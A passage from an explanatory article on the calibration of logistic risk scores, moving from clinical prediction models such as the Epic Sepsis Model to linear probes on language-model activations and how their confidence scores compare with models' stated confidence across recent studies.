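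Slopes can also be too high. *Performance of CAC-prob in predicting coronary artery calcium score* reports a test on 329 patients in which both slopes were above 1 (1.28 and 1.06). Every feature had a slightly stronger association with the outcome than in the original 360 patients. With samples this small, the differences could be due to chance.

The best-known failure is the first Epic Sepsis Model, a penalised logistic regression that the software company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found poor calibration and an AUC of 0.63, well below the developer's figures. At an alert threshold of 6 on its 100-point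 scale, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A score can be well calibrated for one definition of a disease and badly calibrated for another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as a feature, which may have made it look better in the developer's tests. When a patient is on antibiotics, a doctor usually already suspects an infection.

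Epic replaced the model in 2022 with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each hospital can tune the new version on its own past patients. At four health systems, its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old model at every site. Its scores still weren't interchangeable between hospitals, because the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the logistic version.

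### How often anyone checks

Reviews that count how often researchers check calibration find that many never do:

| Review | Models or tests | Share with any check of calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Models in clinical use | 56 models, during development | 32% |
| Kidney transplants | 156 reports of models | 45% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 29 external validations | 31% |

The first row comes from *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025), which covered only models that hospitals or patients had started to use. Only 27% of those models had any external validation, and about a quarter were logistic regressions. In the second review, *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, only 11 of the 156 reports gave a slope or an intercept. The third, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, found that 97%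 of the same validations reported how well the model ranked people.

It is much less clear how often calibration fails. *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers* reports calibration results for 22 externally validated models. The original researchers called all but two well calibrated, but for 14 models the evidence was a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into risk groups and tests whether the scores differ significantly from the observed frequencies. A badly calibrated score can easily pass this test when there are few patients, and Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it has little statistical power and doesn't measure the size of the error.

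### What outcomes can't reveal

All these checks compare scores with the frequency of outcomes in groups of patients. They can't confirm a single patient's score, because each patient has only one outcome. If a patient with a score of 0.30 turns out to have cancer, the true probability could have been 0.05, 0.30 or 0.90.

It isn't obvious what one patient's true probability would be. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue that truly individual risks don't exist, because of what philosophers call the reference class problem. A 60-year-old woman with an ovarian tumour belongs to the group of 60-year-old women with such tumours, the smaller group who also have a high level of a certain protein in their blood, and countless others. Each group has its own frequency of cancer, so her probability depends on which features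 are used to define the group. The true probability in the earlier theory is well defined only because the theory fixes the list of features in advance.

In practice, classifiers that use the same features can give the same patient very different scores. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 classifiers at each of several training-set sizes to predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant from the same six features, then scored the same 100 patients with each classifier. They varied the training sample, as bootstrap studies do, but also the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and handling missing values, and the hospital that supplied the training data. With 10,000 synthetic training cases modelled on real patients, the middle 95% of a patient's scores from their preferred logistic regression spanned 0.04 on average. Across all the variations, the same range averaged 0.39, and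 for one patient it was 0.99.

The average AUC was at least 0.92 across all variations, and average calibration hardly changed. Some variations were surely worse choices than others, so the scores don't all deserve equal weight.

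## Logistic scores computed from neural network activations

Clinical risk scores use features that a doctor could list, such as age and blood pressure, whereas a neural network learns its own. Its layers turn the input into a long list of numbers called activations. If the network sorts cases into two classes, its last layer computes a logistic score from the final activations, which makes that layer a linear classifier on learned features. The earlier theory doesn't quite cover this case, because training also fits the features to the same labels that the last layer has to predict.

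A linear probe avoids this complication. Researchers take a trained language model, leave its weights unchanged, and record the activations at one layer while it processes a text. They then train a separate linear classifier on those activations, with one weight for each activation, usually several thousand. Many recent probes predict whether the model's answer to a question is correct.

### Stated confidence, token probabilities and probe scores

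A language model can also state how confident it is. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. It answered York (the correct answer is Glasgow) and stated a confidence of 85 out of 100. Their probe gave York a score of 0.665. The usual training for reasoning models rewards only correct answers, so it does not directly reward a model for stating calibrated confidence.

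Another option is to use the probabilities that the model computes for its next token, which is a word or part of one. One can ask whether an answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If the model's last layer gives these tokens the logits z_yes and z_no, the share of "Yes" is

exp(z_yes)/(exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = σ(z_yes − z_no)

A score computed from a language model's logits is also a logistic score, because each logit is a weighted sum of the final activations. Its weights come from the language model's training, whereas a probe's weights come from answers labelled right or wrong. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compared the two scores on medical statements. The probe's AUC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher for two small language models, but the AUCs differed by at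 most 0.01 for two larger ones.

### Overconfident networks and distant inputs

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) did much to spread the belief that deep networks are overconfident. In its experiments, a 110-layer image classifier was much more confident than accurate, while a small network with a 1998 design was close to calibrated. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the scores more extreme, as in logistic regression on separable data.

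Their finding was about the networks of that time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest and most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* later found that recent large image networks tended to be underconfident on familiar images. We therefore can't tell from a network's depth and size alone whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

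A more general problem is that the score can be close to 0 or 1 for inputs far from the training data, because it depends only on which side of the decision boundary the input is on and how far away it is. Suppose a linear classifier without an intercept gives a case a pre-activation of 0.5, and so a score of 0.62. Multiplying all the features by ten raises the pre-activation to 5 and the score to 0.993, even if no training cases were near the new point. For any nonzero pre-activation, the score approaches 0 or 1 as the multiplier grows.

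*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves a similar result for a large class of deep networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the network's logits are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. An input that keeps moving away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the network behaves like a linear classifier, and its confidence almost always tends to 1.

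Language models rescale their activations at many points, so a probe rarely gets an input ten times as large as its training cases. But smaller changes can still make its scores unreliable. If an unfamiliar writing style shifts the pre-activation by 3, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.95.

### Results that conflict

Several studies have found that probe scores are much better calibrated than stated confidence, but there are exceptions:

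| Model and task | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, trivia questions | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-14B, hard factual questions | 0.075 | 0.661 |
| Forecasting model, news events | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Forecasting model, questions from another news source | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B judge, checkable tasks | 0.069 | 0.213 |
| The same judge, an easier benchmark | 0.190 | 0.007 |

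The first two rows come from Xi and colleagues, who trained a penalized logistic regression probe on about 10,000 answers to trivia questions. The model answered only 6.6% of the hard questions correctly but usually stated high confidence. Although the probe was not trained on hard questions, its scores were far more realistic than the model's stated confidence.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a language model that had been tuned to predict news events. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. A probe of its activations was better calibrated than its stated confidence but no better at ranking forecasts (both had an AUC of 0.76). The probe's measured expected calibration error (ECE) may slightly understate its true error, because the 3,020 test forecasts answer only 302 different questions and the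 researchers appear to have used those same questions to pick the best layer and type of probe. They also trained probes for two general-purpose language models on 11,835 forecasts each. Those probes had ECEs of 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence.

The last two rows are about judges, which are language models that compare two responses and decide which is better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. The fine-tuned Llama judge in the table was right between 54% and 72% of the time on the tasks used for training, but 84% of the time on the easier benchmark. The probe was underconfident on that benchmark because it had been trained on tasks where the judge made more mistakes. The judge's stated confidence did well there, probably because the judge states roughly the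 same high confidence everywhere and its accuracy on this benchmark was high enough to match.

Training can also improve stated confidence. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence numbers in Qwen3-14B's answers with probe scores and trained the model's base version on the edited answers. The ECE of its stated confidence on trivia questions fell from 0.178 to 0.024. Sarfati and colleagues tested a model trained to state calibrated confidence on competition mathematics. After isotonic regression, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, although the probe ranked the answers better.

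The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues were much worse calibrated. They took 500 exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had another language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained logistic regressions on 800 textbook statements and tested them on new questions in every style. The mean ECE across four language models and the four styles was 0.341, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.135.

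For textbook statements alone, the ECE was 0.231 before Platt scaling and 0.086 after it. Each of these tests used only 100 statements in ten bins, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier that spread its scores evenly over the bins would have a measured ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The ECE of 0.086 is therefore no evidence that the corrected scores are miscalibrated, but 0.231 is too large for chance to explain.

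For one question about p-values, a probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, got results between these extremes. Kale trained probes on activations from five language models, taken either before or after the model answered. With 600 training examples, the post-answer probes had average ECEs of 0.104 on factual questions, 0.153 on logic and 0.224 on mathematics. A "future-confidence" probe reads the activations before the answer but is trained to predict the post-answer probe's score. On factual questions it had an ECE of 0.133, compared with 0.161 for a probe trained directly on whether the answers were right. A future-confidence probe is useful when generating a full answer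 takes a lot of compute.

### Does theory explain the differences?

The studies used very different training sets and methods:

| Study | Training cases (n) | Weights (d) | Penalty | Loss | ECE on similar cases | ECE on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 800 | 2,304 to 4,096 | Squared weights, fixed strength | Logistic | 0.231 | 0.356 to 0.400 (other styles) |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 9,987 | 5,120 | Squared weights, tuned strength | Logistic | 0.015 | 0.014 to 0.078 (other question sets) |
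| Sarfati and colleagues, forecasting model | Over 40,000 | 4,096 in the last layer | Early stopping | Logistic | 0.044 | 0.064 to 0.140 (other news sources) |
| Radharapu and colleagues, six judges | 4,000 | 4,096 to 8,192 | Weight decay | Squared | 0.018 to 0.093 | 0.048 to 0.190 (other benchmarks) |
| Kale, after the answer | 600 | 128 | Squared weights, fixed strength | Logistic | 0.104 to 0.224 | Not reported |

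(Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Kale has only 128 weights because a standard method, principal component analysis, first compressed the activations to the 128 directions in which they vary most.)

Any explanation of the pattern is an inference, because the studies differ in language model, task and many other respects, and none was designed to test the theory.

The medical result fits the theory best. With fewer cases than weights, the training data are almost certainly separable, and only the penalty keeps the weights finite. The penalty seems to have been too weak. If all scores were practically 0 or 1, the ECE would equal the error rate. On the full set of 200 textbook test statements, the ECE was about three quarters of the error rate for each of the four models.

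Xi and colleagues had 12 times as many cases, but that can't be the whole explanation. Their Qwen probe had just under two cases per weight. With normally distributed features, that is few enough for the training data to be separable at any level of label noise, so without a penalty the probe's scores would probably have been extreme too. They chose the penalty on validation data, and it was one of the strongest of the 11 they tried. This agrees with the theoretical result that a well-tuned penalty can nearly calibrate the whole scale.

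However, the effect of a penalty depends on the size of the activations. For another language model, Ministral, Xi and colleagues ended up with the same penalty setting as Mishra and colleagues, and their probe still had an ECE of 0.023. If all activations were ten times as large, weights a tenth as large would give the same scores, and a penalty on the squared weights would be a hundred times smaller. A default setting can therefore be strong for one layer and negligible for another.

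The tasks also differed in difficulty. The Qwen probe had an AUC of 0.95 on trivia questions, and the medical probes averaged 0.78 on textbook statements. A probe that makes few mistakes has less room to be overconfident, so some of the difference in ECE would remain even if the probes were trained equally well.

The number of cases per weight doesn't explain why the judges' probes had low calibration error. For a judge with 70 billion parameters, Radharapu and colleagues had about half a case per weight, but the probe's ECE on checkable tasks was 0.025. The reason may be that they used a squared loss, which penalises weighted sums above 1 even when the label is positive, so separable data don't push the weights towards infinity. They also clipped the weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1 instead of applying the logistic function, so the model isn't logistic regression.

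They also compared the squared loss with the logistic loss. For this judge, the ECE on the checkable tasks was 0.037 with the squared loss and 0.150 with the logistic loss. The comparison may be unfair to the logistic loss, because the only conversion they describe is clipping the weighted sum. If they also did this to the probes trained with the logistic loss, a weighted sum of 0, which means 50% under the logistic function, became a confidence of 0, and a weighted sum of 1, which means 73%, became a confidence of 1.

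Kale found that logistic regression was better calibrated than ridge regression, which uses squared loss. Their ECEs on factual questions after the answer were 0.104 and 0.222, respectively. The choice of loss doesn't have a consistent effect on calibration across these studies.

When Kale changed only the number of training examples, the ECE measured after the answer fell from about 0.25 with 25 examples to 0.17 with 500, averaged over the five models and three kinds of question. The theory predicts this decrease, but its exact formulas don't apply, because the probes were trained with a penalty and nobody has shown that the compressed activations behave like normally distributed features.

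The forecasting probe is closer to a small neural network than to ordinary logistic regression, because it computes 4,096 features from the activations using more than 500,000 trained weights in addition to those in its last layer. Sarfati and colleagues used the same data and loss to train a second kind of probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations over the text. It ranked the forecasts about as well but was persistently overconfident, so plenty of data and the logistic loss are evidently not enough for calibration.

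The d/n theory doesn't cover shifts in the data, and these shifts raised the ECE in most of the tests. For one medical probe, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong statements was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient style and 0.04 for colloquial style. Cutoffs estimated from 200 statements are noisy, but differences this large suggest that writing style moved nearly all the scores in the same direction. A stronger penalty might have reduced the shift, but it wouldn't have removed its cause.

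### Scores for individual answers

A well-calibrated probe can still be poor at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers per question. For Qwen, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time across all questions, but only 65% of the time when both answered the same question. The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Picking the answer with the highest score worked about as well as a majority vote. The scores have a large grouping loss, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues define it, which recalibration cannot remove.

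We can measure the pointwise error of a language model's scores when they describe a question rather than an answer. The model can answer the same question a hundred times, and the fraction of right answers is a good estimate of the true probability that it answers correctly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured pointwise error this way for three language models and seven sets of questions, using probes that read the activations before the model began its answer.

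On trivia questions, the probe for Olmo-3-7B had a mean squared error of 0.110, so its scores were typically about 0.33 away from the true probabilities. Sampling noise can account for at most 0.0025 of the mean squared error. Always outputting the model's average success rate would have given an error of about 0.19, so the probe was informative but far from accurate for individual questions. On a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B was right only 3.1% of the time. Its probe had an error of 0.031, which was no better than always outputting 0.031, since that would have given an error of at most 0.030.

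Stated confidence was better than the probe for the third model, gpt-oss-20b. After isotonic regression, its error was lower than the probe's on six sets of questions and equal on the seventh. Even without any correction, its error was lower on five. A probe therefore doesn't always give a better confidence estimate than asking the language model does.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also used repeated answers, training a ridge regression to predict the success rate from activations. The averages for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart along the direction found in a Qwen model, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. If both groups were normally distributed with equal variances, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.91, and a logistic score with the right slope and intercept would be calibrated, but the separation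 doesn't guarantee that a particular probe has that slope.

### Retrained probes

None of these studies reports how much retraining the probe on new cases changes a given answer's score. Radharapu and colleagues used three splits into training and test data and found that the calibration measures had standard deviations near zero. Kale also used three splits and reported averages with confidence intervals. But individual scores can change a lot while ECE stays stable, just as they did while AUC stayed stable in the heart-attack classifiers. Mishra and colleagues resampled their test questions, which measures uncertainty about the AUC but leaves the probe unchanged.

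Xi and colleagues averaged three probes trained with different random seeds. This probably made almost no difference, because a penalised logistic regression has only one minimum. Their comparison of settings is more informative. For each language model, 40 combinations of layer, type of activation and penalty were nearly tied on the validation data. On one of the other question sets, the Qwen probe they selected had an ECE of 0.014, but the worst of the 40 had 0.079. On the hard factual questions, the selected probe had 0.075 and the worst had 0.132. All of these are far better than stated confidence, but the researchers couldn't use validation data from one set of questions to identify the probe that would be best calibrated on another.

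When a probe has two or fewer training cases per weight, individual scores are likely to vary between training sets, though a strong penalty on the weights would reduce the variation. Researchers could measure this variation by training a few hundred probes on different samples of answers, which takes little computation once the activations are stored. With a large collection of questions, they could use separate training sets instead of bootstrap samples.
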